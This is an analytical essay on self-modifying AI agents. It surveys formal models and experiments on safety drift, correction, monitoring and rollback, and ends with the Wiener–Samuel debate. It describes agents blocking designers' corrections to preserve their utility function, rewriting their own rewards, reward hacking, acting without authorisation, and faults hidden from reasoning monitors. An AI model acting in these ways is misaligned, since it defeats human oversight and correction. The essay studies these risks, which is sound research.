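hedonistic: Q = E[ uₜ₊₁(h) + γ V(h, π) ]

ignorant: Q = E[ uₜ(h) + γ V(h, π) ]

realistic: Q = E[ uₜ(h) + γ V(h, πₜ₊₁) ]

Here h is the history through the present step, E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything that comes later. The present utility function is uₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. The present policy is π, and πₜ₊₁ is the one the system will actually follow afterwards.

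The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores the future with its present function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present function but predicts how it would act after modifying itself.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the original function gives 0.6 for each step of honest work. The discounted total for working forever is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent can instead replace its function with one that gives every situation the value 1. Suppose it works for one last step while making the change and then stops, because idleness now scores as well as anything else.

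| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since the two tie |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10, the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. In the worst case, such an agent then acts only to keep itself running so that it continues to receive the false score, and it is hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down.

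The ignorant agent expects 6 either way, because it wrongly assumes that it will keep working after the change. It therefore has no reason to either seek or avoid rewriting itself, and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent recognizes that it will be idle after the change, so it expects only 0.6 from the change, for its last step of work.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also be optimal under its original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the agent is defined to maximise exactly what they measure. The Gödel machine is an agent of this kind, because it evaluates every rewrite by its old utility function.

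The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that neither its utility nor its surroundings respond to the modification itself. It also covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone but might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

### What happens when the agent is slightly imperfect

No real system always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the same model and let the agent fall short by a small amount, ε. Its first choice, including the choice of its successor, may be worth up to ε less than the best one. They found that the worst possible loss then grows exponentially:

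worst-case loss at step t = min( ε / γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ) )

The growth comes from discounting. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 that begins at step 40 counts as about 0.016 at step 1. An agent choosing its successor can therefore overlook a disaster far enough ahead.

If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the start, 0.26 at step 10, 0.74 at step 20 and 2.1 at step 30. By step 40 it exceeds 6, the full value of honest work in the example. For an equally imperfect agent that cannot modify itself, the possible loss never exceeds 0.1.

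Limited knowledge does less harm. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε in every situation, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2 at both step 1 and step 40. The agent's original error persists but doesn't grow, because the agent never installs a successor that it judges to be worse.

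That result is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes the wrong function is always close to the right one. The firm that rewarded repairs but left out checking made an error with no such limit, and a perfect optimiser would preserve that error too.

The exponential result also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody ever corrects it, and that the future has no end. Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that every such agent will do so badly. Someone who really cares less about later steps loses little, since the loss discounted back to the start never exceeds ε. The people at risk are those who care about step 40 for its own sake and used a discount only to keep the calculation manageable. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly, and with γ at 0.99 the possible loss at step 40 is only 0.15.

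### When changing a goal serves it

Even a perfectly rational agent may have a reason to give up its goal. James Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that cares only about making paperclips. The machine realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to what the programmers want. This is a good move even by the old function, because a machine that cares partly about paperclips makes more of them than one that has been switched off.

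The change helps the machine only if other agents can at least partly see it and treat the machine better because of it. Everitt and colleagues excluded this situation by assuming that the surroundings do not respond to self-modification, so their proof is compatible with the paperclip story.

A series of such changes can end badly by the standard of the original objective. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip machine forms an alliance with one that makes thumbtacks, and that each gives both goals equal weight. A stronger machine that assigns positive value to thumbtacks and negative value to paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under their shared function, so they agree. The first machine now assigns negative value to paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the function it had at the time. It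 could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was bad by its first function, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

Miller and colleagues present these cases as exceptions to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They could equally have called them exceptions to goal preservation. The choice of label doesn't affect the dependence claim, because either way the machine's bargaining position, rather than its designer, has determined its goal.

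Häggström has raised another possibility, which *A Short Critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* summarises. Objective moral truths might override a harmful goal if they exist and if understanding them is enough to motivate an agent. Both conditions are controversial. Bostrom had already argued that a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. A realistic agent that foresaw moral truths changing its goal would also have a reason to avoid learning about them. If its goal did change, the system would no longer be doing what its designer intended, however good its reasons were.

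### Are these tendencies faults?

Omohundro and Bostrom describe goal preservation and similar tendencies as dangers. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that these tendencies are ordinary features of complex artefacts, and that people should manage them because eliminating them is impossible.

Aristotle held that natural things have their own ends, whereas artefacts get theirs from outside. An oak grows by its own nature, but its wood becomes a bed only if someone makes it into one. Once a carpenter sets out to do so, the frame has to be stable and roughly level. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, because it holds only if someone has set the end. Fourie applies the idea to AI systems. If developers train a system to pursue an objective over a long period where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though nobody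 asked for it. He adds that other unwanted behaviour arises by accident, when a training method, a user's request and a piece of infrastructure combine in a way nobody foresaw.

Fourie's account explains well how a tendency can be unintended without being a malfunction. It also keeps part of the instrumental view, because he holds that the ends of AI systems come from people even when the systems modify themselves. But his distinction between managing a tendency and eliminating it is not very sharp. If a tendency is necessary only relative to an end, a designer can remove it by setting a different end. For example, gaining more territory would not help a program that has ten seconds to check a proof.

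Fourie similarly proposes shorter planning horizons, so that a system has less reason to gather resources or protect itself. But if developers shorten a self-modifying system's horizon by discounting the future more steeply, the result of Tětek and colleagues implies that the worst-case drift becomes faster. The system would have less reason to resist its owners, but also less reason to choose its successors carefully.

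### The dilemma for neutrality

More generally, a self-modifying system may resist its designer's corrections if it keeps its objective perfectly, but it may drift away from what the designer wanted if it does not keep it.

The realistic agent shows why keeping an objective can be a problem. Suppose the designers discover that its utility function measured the wrong thing and want to install a better one. By the old function, the corrected agent's work will be worth only 0.2 a step, or 2 in total. If the agent does one more step of work and then accepts the correction, the value is 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. If it spends that step blocking the correction and then carries on as before, the value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The agent therefore blocks the correction, for the same reason that it refused to set its own utility to 1.

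Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents. They do not prove that such agents would resist, because in their model only the agent can modify itself. To resist, a real system would also need to know that a correction was coming and have a way to block its designers.

If the agent can resist changes to its objective, the dependence claim holds only for the specified objective, and the control claim fails. This would be harmless if the specified objective matched the intended goal, but most objectives leave something out, so designers will often have reason to change them.

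If a system's objective drifts, the designer's intentions gradually stop explaining what the system does, so the dependence claim fails. The control claim may still hold if the designer notices the drift in time, because a system that does not protect its objective is less likely to resist repair.

### Does uncertainty about the objective help?

A designer might try to avoid this problem by building a system that is unsure what its owners want and treats their corrections as information. Suppose the bug-fixing agent believes with probability p that the firm prefers speed to safety, where p is at least one half. It earns 0.6 a step if it guesses the firm's preference correctly and nothing otherwise. The agent can guess at once, which is worth 6p, or use one step to let the firm tell it, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. When p is 0.5, guessing is worth only 3, so the agent has a good reason to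 accept guidance. When p is above 0.9, it does better to ignore the firm and act on its guess.

Uncertainty therefore protects the control claim only while it lasts. An agent that is 95 per cent sure and wrong would pass up the correction when the firm most needs to make one. If corrections were less burdensome, the agent would have to be more confident before passing one up, but it would still do so at some level of confidence.

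It also matters whether the uncertainty is in the agent's utility function or in its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because the future function is worse when judged by its present one. The designer can avoid this by keeping the function fixed and letting only the agent's beliefs change. Miller and colleagues give an example of such a function in a different context. An agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false does not need a new goal when somebody proves the conjecture. Similarly, an agent could have the fixed goal of doing whatever the firm wants, and learn what that is.

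But somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence of the firm's wishes. If the rule is that an employee's approval shows what the firm wants, the agent will protect that rule even after the firm finds that tired employees approve everything. The same dilemma therefore applies to the rule about evidence, though it may be less severe, since such a rule can correct many mistakes about particular tasks.

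### Can a system accept correction and still not drift?

The ignorant agent has no reason to resist correction, because it expects the same total utility whatever happens to its code. For the same reason, it is indifferent between a repair and damage to its circuits. A designer who wants the agent to be indifferent to her corrections but not to damage has to get it to tell the two apart, and the formulas of Everitt and colleagues don't do that.

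She could also rely on her power to switch the system off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* says that a system may accept new goals if refusing would be worse by its current ones, and compares this to defeated armies and to criminals who agree to rehabilitation. In the example, the realistic agent would accept a correction worth 2.4 if refusing meant immediate shutdown, which is worth nothing. The threat works only while it is credible, so it gives the agent no reason to accept correction once the agent can prevent the shutdown.

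Designers today mostly keep the objective where the program cannot write to it. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold against a powerful system, which would try to get around them. If developers made it averse to editing its own code, for instance, it might build other programs to do the computing it could not do itself. He may be right about the systems he had in mind, but that does not show that barriers are useless against weaker ones.

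If correction works, it also limits drift. If the owner of the imperfect agent restored the original version every ten steps, with ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the worst-case loss would be at most 0.26 instead of 6. This assumes that restoring the old version undoes the damage and that the agent does not interfere. Tětek and colleagues left correction out of their model and described the problem of making it reliable for powerful AI as "far from solved". A system that accepted correction could therefore avoid both halves of the dilemma, but designers do not yet know how to guarantee one. Until they do, this solution depends on the control claim, which is itself disputed.

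### How far do present agents fit these models?

Agents built on language models match the theory only loosely. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has an explicit utility function and compares the long-term value of each possible change to itself. The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine had no such function and made no such comparisons. Their objective lasted whether or not they valued it, because the search kept applying the same benchmark.

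These agents come closest to the ignorant agent. Many of them lost the ability to edit code, the kind of accidental self-damage that Everitt and colleagues predict for agents that do not foresee the effects of their own changes. The agent that removed the markers looks more like the hedonistic one, since its score rose without the work improving. But it changed the evidence that the scoring rule used rather than the rule itself, and the theorems do not cover that.

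The results about imperfect agents probably apply qualitatively to language models, which also make suboptimal choices. The numerical results do not, because nobody knows a language model's ε or has shown that its errors stay below any fixed limit, and most language model agents have no discount factor to put into the formula.

There is little direct evidence that current systems protect their goals. Fourie describes the empirical evidence for instrumental goals in general as limited. *A Short Critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* mentions that OpenAI's o1 showed signs of deception in tests that involved shutting it down or modifying it. Omohundro's argument predicts such behavior, but it could have other explanations, such as imitation of stories in the training data.

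It is also unclear what such an agent would be protecting. Its objective is spread over the trained weights, the instructions in the harness and the test that selects its successors, and any of these can change while the others stay the same. An agent may follow a new instruction on every job without resistance and still have a habit in its weights that no instruction removes. The notes it writes for itself may also slowly change how it interprets an instruction that nobody has edited. Researchers can measure this drift without first settling whether the agent has a utility function.

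## What do experiments find when agents revise themselves?

The simplest way to look for drift is to give an agent the same safety test before and after it revises itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows in a task). They use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's changes to itself lead to harmful results nobody intended. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen3 series. Newer models may well score differently, so how these agents went wrong is probably of more lasting interest than the exact figures.

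### What an agent learns from its own notes

The coding agent SE-Agent writes notes on which strategies worked in earlier tasks and reads them when it begins a new one. Shao and colleagues ran it on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it collect notes over three rounds of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Then they gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 instructions to write malicious software. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the instructions without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and the remaining quarter counted as neither a refusal nor a success.

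The weights were identical in both tests, and the notes came from repairing ordinary open-source software. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it applies. Alternatively, a page of practical coding advice may make a model more inclined to write code, whatever the request. Testing the agent with notes of equal length by a human programmer would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, an owner who let this agent keep notes on fixing bugs would also have got an agent that refused far fewer requests for malware.

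In another experiment, the agent's memory held records of past cases and the feedback on each. The researchers wrote 40 test scenarios in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each scenario, the records favoured a shortcut that did not suit the new request. In one, a medical assistant whose soothing advice had always been well received suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Seven models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases on average when they had the records, and never without them. GPT-5 took it least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often.

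Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment, where the specified objective is good feedback. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so these cases show how a model responds to a misleading history, but not how often an agent would create one itself.

One longer simulation did let the agent build its own history. A customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and researchers tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating for it. It then came to associate refunds with high ratings, which can lead such an agent to offer refunds that customers never asked for.

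Ten queries at one simulated service desk are weak evidence about when such a collapse is likely. But the cause is unusually clear from the logs, and a firm that had inspected this agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

### Changes to weights, workflow and tools

Changes to the weights produced a slower decline in safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them, while a program checks the answers. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after this training. When they trained two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety fell gradually, although the models' problems contained nothing openly harmful. This was not strictly self-modification, since researchers started the training. The change was more obvious in SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks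 built around its own recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on a set of programming exercises. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement had the model write three separate solutions, then used another step to pick the most promising one. This arrangement looked harmless, but on RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent and successful malicious programs rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. Shao and colleagues traced part of this to the picking step, which tended to choose fuller answers. Given one program that contacted an attacker's server and another that only printed a message pretending to, it picked the first.

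Repeated attempts may be another part of the explanation. If a model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, it will refuse three times in a row only 4.8 per cent of the time, which is close to the 5.6 per cent that the researchers measured. Attempts at the same instruction are not independent, so the match may be partly chance. But the calculation shows how an arrangement that makes a model more reliable at exercises can also make it more reliable at complying with harmful requests.

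To test the tools agents make for themselves, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive file, and the agent could write a small program to do this and keep it. The second was to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. In about half of these cases the saved tool had a security hole, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

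The 65.5 per cent figure measures unsafe behaviour but not drift, because an agent that wrote new code for every task might leave the same flaws. Reusing a tool does add a separate problem, because a mistake in it can recur each time the agent uses it.

### Comparing an agent with an unrevised twin

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that comparisons of this kind do not show whether a particular failure came from the agent's revisions or from chance. Language model agents often behave differently on two attempts at the same task. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, therefore pairs each agent that can revise itself with one that cannot.

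The agents are personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars, bank records and health records. Each can revise one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills. The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks, one for each combination of the three parts, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The harms are breaching privacy, carrying information or rules into a setting where they do not belong, making claims without evidence, and acting without proper authorisation.

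Each sequence contains ten tasks. During the first five, the agent works on ordinary requests, receives feedback and may revise itself. The requests stress efficiency, completeness or consistency, and none includes an instruction to drop a safeguard. The researchers then switch off self-revision and give the agent five safety tests, each of which it can complete without doing harm. Across three models, there are 720 safety tests in total.

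Agents that revised themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for their unrevised counterparts. Completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and revised part of the agent, by between 2.5 and 33.8 percentage points. It fell by 12.5 points when Kimi K2.5 revised its tools, because the new tools were of little use beyond the tasks it had made them for.

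The revised agents also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9 per cent), while the unrevised agents failed none.

| Revised agents | Safety failures in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |
| Revising tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Revising standing instructions | 93 | 38.8% |
| Revising memory procedures | 89 | 37.1% |

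Failure rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. After revising their memory procedures, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0 per cent of the tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8 per cent. The area of life and the kind of harm affected the failure rate much less.

Most failures began when an agent applied a sensible lesson too widely. An agent that had usefully combined details from several sources for one task might write a rule to do so for all future tasks, including those where the recipient should not see some of the details. New rules containing words such as "always" often took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the file. One revised tool hid sensitive details only when the agent asked it to, rather than by default.

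Das and colleagues built their tests by searching for failures, so these failure rates do not measure how common such failures are. For each sequence, they started with twelve possible safety tests and kept five that the unrevised agent passed. A program then reworded each test up to five times to find a version that the revised agent would fail and its twin would pass. The zero in 720 is therefore largely a product of the method.

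The results for every wording the search tried better show how often the agents fail. Over 3,435 attempts each, the revised agents failed 1,105 times (32.2 per cent) and the unrevised agents 833 times (24.3 per cent). In 514 cases only the revised agent failed, and in 242 only the unrevised one did. So self-revision raised the number of failures by about a third, though the unrevised agents were already far from safe.

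Even this comparison is probably biased against the revised agents, because the search generated new wordings by looking for ones that made those agents fail. Many of the wordings are variants of each other, so the researchers' very small p-values overstate how certain the result is. Kimi K2.5 judged all the answers, including its own. The benchmark gives good evidence that self-revision can cause failures of this kind, but only a rough idea of how much it adds to them.

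### When the rules change and the program does not

A revision can also become unsafe long after an agent makes it, if an assumption it depends on stops being true. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), using small programs that need permission to act. They are not the team that built the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they borrow some of that system's code.

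Each program started as a correct version that asked the permission system before every protected action. Each request used 12 units. A language model then rewrote the program over several generations to reduce the number of units it used, with instructions to preserve every rule. An obvious way to do this is to remember an earlier answer and check only whether the permission's version number has changed, which uses 1 unit. This shortcut was safe under the initial rules, and the programs that used it passed all the tests.

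After four generations, the researchers changed the rules. In one variant, a permission could depend on another permission above it, just as an assistant may sign contracts only while her manager has the authority to sign them. If the manager loses that authority, the assistant loses hers too, but the version number on her permission stays the same. A program that relies on the version number will therefore keep acting after its permission has lapsed.

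The experiment had 24 histories for each of three editors. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised acted without authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All 72 original programs also remained correct, because they still asked every time.

This failure differs in kind from the refunds. The program behaved exactly as it had before, and a human programmer in a hurry could have written the same shortcut. Self-modification adds the risk that nobody notices the assumption when it enters the code. The failure was also easy to repair, since ordinary editing replaced the unsafe programs in the next generation once the researchers gave the editors the new rules and tests.

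### Why a known failure can stay in use

An easy repair does not help if the system never runs the repaired version. Zhang and colleagues found that the system's rules for choosing which program to run could keep a program in use after tests had shown it was unsafe.

One cause was the use of old scores. The researchers placed their task inside two existing search systems, OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its rules for choosing parents and updating its archive. They ran 48 histories and changed the permission rules after the eighth edit. When the system picked its program by stored scores, it kept the same unsafe program through the hundredth edit in 22 of the 48 histories. In each of these histories, the archive also contained a correct program.

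In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a shortcut at the third edit that scored about 0.11. It would have scored zero under the new rules, and the archive held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits. The system kept choosing the shortcut because nobody had told it to rescore old programs. When the researchers refreshed the scores, it immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit, before the editor had written any more code.

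With fresh scores, none of the 48 histories ended with an unsafe program on the study's main tests. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, three did, compared with 25 under the old scores. Retesting removed most of the problem, but it could reveal only faults that the tests covered. The problem did not arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine's published runs, because its benchmark stayed the same throughout.

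Another cause was the rule for what happens when every candidate fails. If the current program and both proposed replacements fail their tests, a system that rejects the replacements will keep running a faulty program. Starting from 42 failed programs, the researchers found 14 cases in which both replacements also failed, six with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all 14, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, and switching to the original restored safety.

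The choice of which program to edit mattered too. In another experiment, which also began with 42 failed programs, three other editors left 14 unsafe after six generations of edits to the failed code, but only one when they worked from the original code. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so this problem may shrink as editors improve. The other two problems will not, because they come from rules that people wrote for the system around the editor.

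### Warnings, monitors and tests

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, mostly extra instructions. They told agents to treat memories as "for reference only" and to decide each case independently, and they added an instruction to consider safety to the workflow's selection step.

| Test | Before revision | After revision | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the coding agent with notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
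| Harmful shortcuts with misleading records | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals under the optimised workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each instruction reversed roughly a quarter of the decline. Extra safety training did even less for one of the models that had trained itself, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. An instruction worked better against malicious code hidden in tools from the internet. When told to check such tools before using them, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0 per cent of the dangerous ones, up from 7.3 per cent. These were first attempts, and adding a sentence to a prompt is about the simplest remedy available, but the results suggest that telling an agent to be careful does not reliably undo what it has learned.

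Das and colleagues tried monitoring the agent's reasoning, the text that many models write before they act. They analysed 480 of these texts from Kimi K2.5. Unrevised agents overrode a safety limit in 20.8 per cent of their texts, and revised agents did so in 39.2 per cent. The researchers then built a monitor to detect such patterns and tested it on 192 of the texts. It correctly flagged 56 of the 79 that led to harmful outputs (70.9 per cent) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 113 harmless ones (9.7 per cent).

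The monitor caught about nine in ten harmful outputs when the agent had revised its instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent when it had revised its tools. In those cases the agent's reasoning can look harmless because the fault is inside the tool. A monitor also needs access to the reasoning, which the maker of Grok 4.3 encrypts. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in this test, where 41 per cent of the outputs were harmful. If one output in a hundred were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would stop about 71 harmful outputs in every 10,000 and interrupt about 960 harmless ones.

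Testing every program before it could run produced the most complete recovery. In their main study of costs, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 starting points through 12 generations, using Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder as editors. Most of the failures occurred on tasks that required a simulated user's consent.

| Rule | Correct at the end, of 288 | Unsafe consent programs, of 72 | Running cost saved |
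|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, with half the tests at first | 193 | 48 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, with half the tests at first | 269 | 7 | 47.9% |
| Run all the tests from the start | 288 | 0 | 43.4% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 0 | 43.5% |

Under validated rollback, the system returns to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or pauses if there is none. Both this rule and full testing kept savings above 43 per cent. They gave up about 17 points of savings, but not all of those savings were real, because some of the cheaper programs had cut costs by skipping required checks. In the first of these conditions, a consent program became unsafe 61 times, and 60 of those changes coincided with a fall in cost.

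The table leaves out the cost of testing. When each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the optimisation saved. At a hundred batches per version, the total cost including testing was still 35 to 37 per cent below that of the original program. A firm that replaces each version of its agent after brief use may therefore find proper testing hard to justify on cost alone.

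Rolling back to an earlier version can also be unsafe. In the study with 72 histories, the latest program that had passed all the old tests was unsafe under the new rules in 20 histories. In another 24 histories, a new requirement made every stored program wrong, including the original, so pausing was the only safe choice. The pauses were short, since the editor produced a correct program within one generation in 23 of these histories and within two in the last.

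These good results depend on conditions that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their programs started out correct, people had written down the rules, and the tests specified which actions were permitted. A personal assistant doesn't work under comparable conditions. For example, whether it may mention a hospital visit to a travel agent depends on why the travel agent needs to know, and nobody has a complete test for that.

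### Drift that nobody wanted

Most research on the safety of self-revising agents concerns attackers. In their June 2026 survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues divide the subject into 25 combinations of system part and revision stage, and judge that 17 have no effective defence. But they also classify some threats as structural, meaning that they arise without an outside adversary, such as "endogenous safety drift" and the creation of unsafe tools. The refunds, the overgeneral rules and the outdated permissions are all structural failures. Zhang and colleagues showed that full testing works against careless shortcuts, but they did not test it against someone trying to plant a shortcut, so their result does not refute the survey's pessimism.

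These failures count against the dependence claim because nobody intended them, even though people caused them by choosing the ratings and writing the faulty rule for keeping programs. Nobody at the simulated service desk wanted to give money away, and the editors of the permission programs had explicit instructions to preserve every rule.

Agents that revise themselves do not always drift, however. Zhang and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 4.7 Flash revise the working notes of agents that handled airline and retail customers. They then replayed conversations in which a customer withdrew permission for an action, and counted how often an agent proposed the action anyway. Agents did so 63 times in 672 tries before the revisions and 57 times after six generations of revisions. This is a serious mistake, but self-revision did not make it more frequent. No study yet shows how often agents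 drift in ordinary use.

The evidence gives more support to the control claim. In each experiment, the researchers could detect the change because they had kept a point of comparison, such as the agent's earlier version or an unrevised twin. Owners who overwrite the old version lose that advantage. Changes to weights are the hardest to undo. A company can store a full copy of the old weights and restore it, so Lin and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they hold that nobody can roll these changes back precisely. But the company would then lose everything the model had learned since, because nobody knows how to remove one bad lesson and leave the rest.

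The theoretical model in which an imperfect agent's losses grow exponentially did not include this kind of correction. The permission experiments suggest that it can work in practice, at least on a small scale. But their programs ran in a restricted environment and could not overwrite the archive, the tests or the rule for choosing which version to run.

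## Can these systems still be defended as tools?

In the experiments on self-revising agents, people supplied the tests, the scores and the starting programs. A defender of the instrumental view can therefore accept all the results and still call the agents tools that somebody set up badly. In 1960, when one of the best learning programs in the world played checkers, two computer pioneers argued over this defence in the journal *Science*.

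### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the dependence claim, the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He noticed that people often inferred the control claim from it, that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference, and he rejected that claim too.

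Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. It gave weights to things like the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and now and then worked out from past games which weights would have best fitted the wins. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the program could beat the person who had written it.

Wiener was thinking of uses where failure does more harm than a lost game of checkers. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might make enough unsaleable bottles to bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." Wiener was distinguishing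 the intended goal from the specified objective, fifteen years before Goodhart's paper. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as the symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines in that decade.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him as saying that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in." A longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his reason, which is that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He made an exception only for infrequent malfunctions. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that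 the human will is an illusion.

Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", and in a draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings." He also pointed out that Wiener had once held much the same view as he did. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a claim Samuel still considered true.

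People who defend learning systems as tools tend to rely on three arguments. The *origin defence* is that everything a program does, including any code it writes later, comes from human choices. The *control defence* is that people set the objective and can stop the process. The *malfunction defence* is that misbehaviour is a defect, as it would be in any machine. All three are compatible with Pitt's argument that only people have values, but they address a different question, which is why a system does what it does.

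### Does everything descend from human choices?

The origin defence is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do anything people knew how to order it to do.

One of Turing's (1950) answers to Lovelace, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is that she was describing the evidence she had, which did not show that a machine could never learn. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns. Neither she nor Babbage had any reason to think of this.

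Turing also considered a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He thought that people who believed machines could not surprise anyone were making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

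Surprise alone does not undermine the origin defence. A roulette wheel surprises gamblers, and nobody thinks that it originates anything. But Turing's answer does show that people can write every line of a program without knowing everything that follows from it. Euclid's axioms, for example, imply many theorems that Euclid never thought of. He put into the axioms everything needed to derive them, but it would be strange to say that he intended them all.

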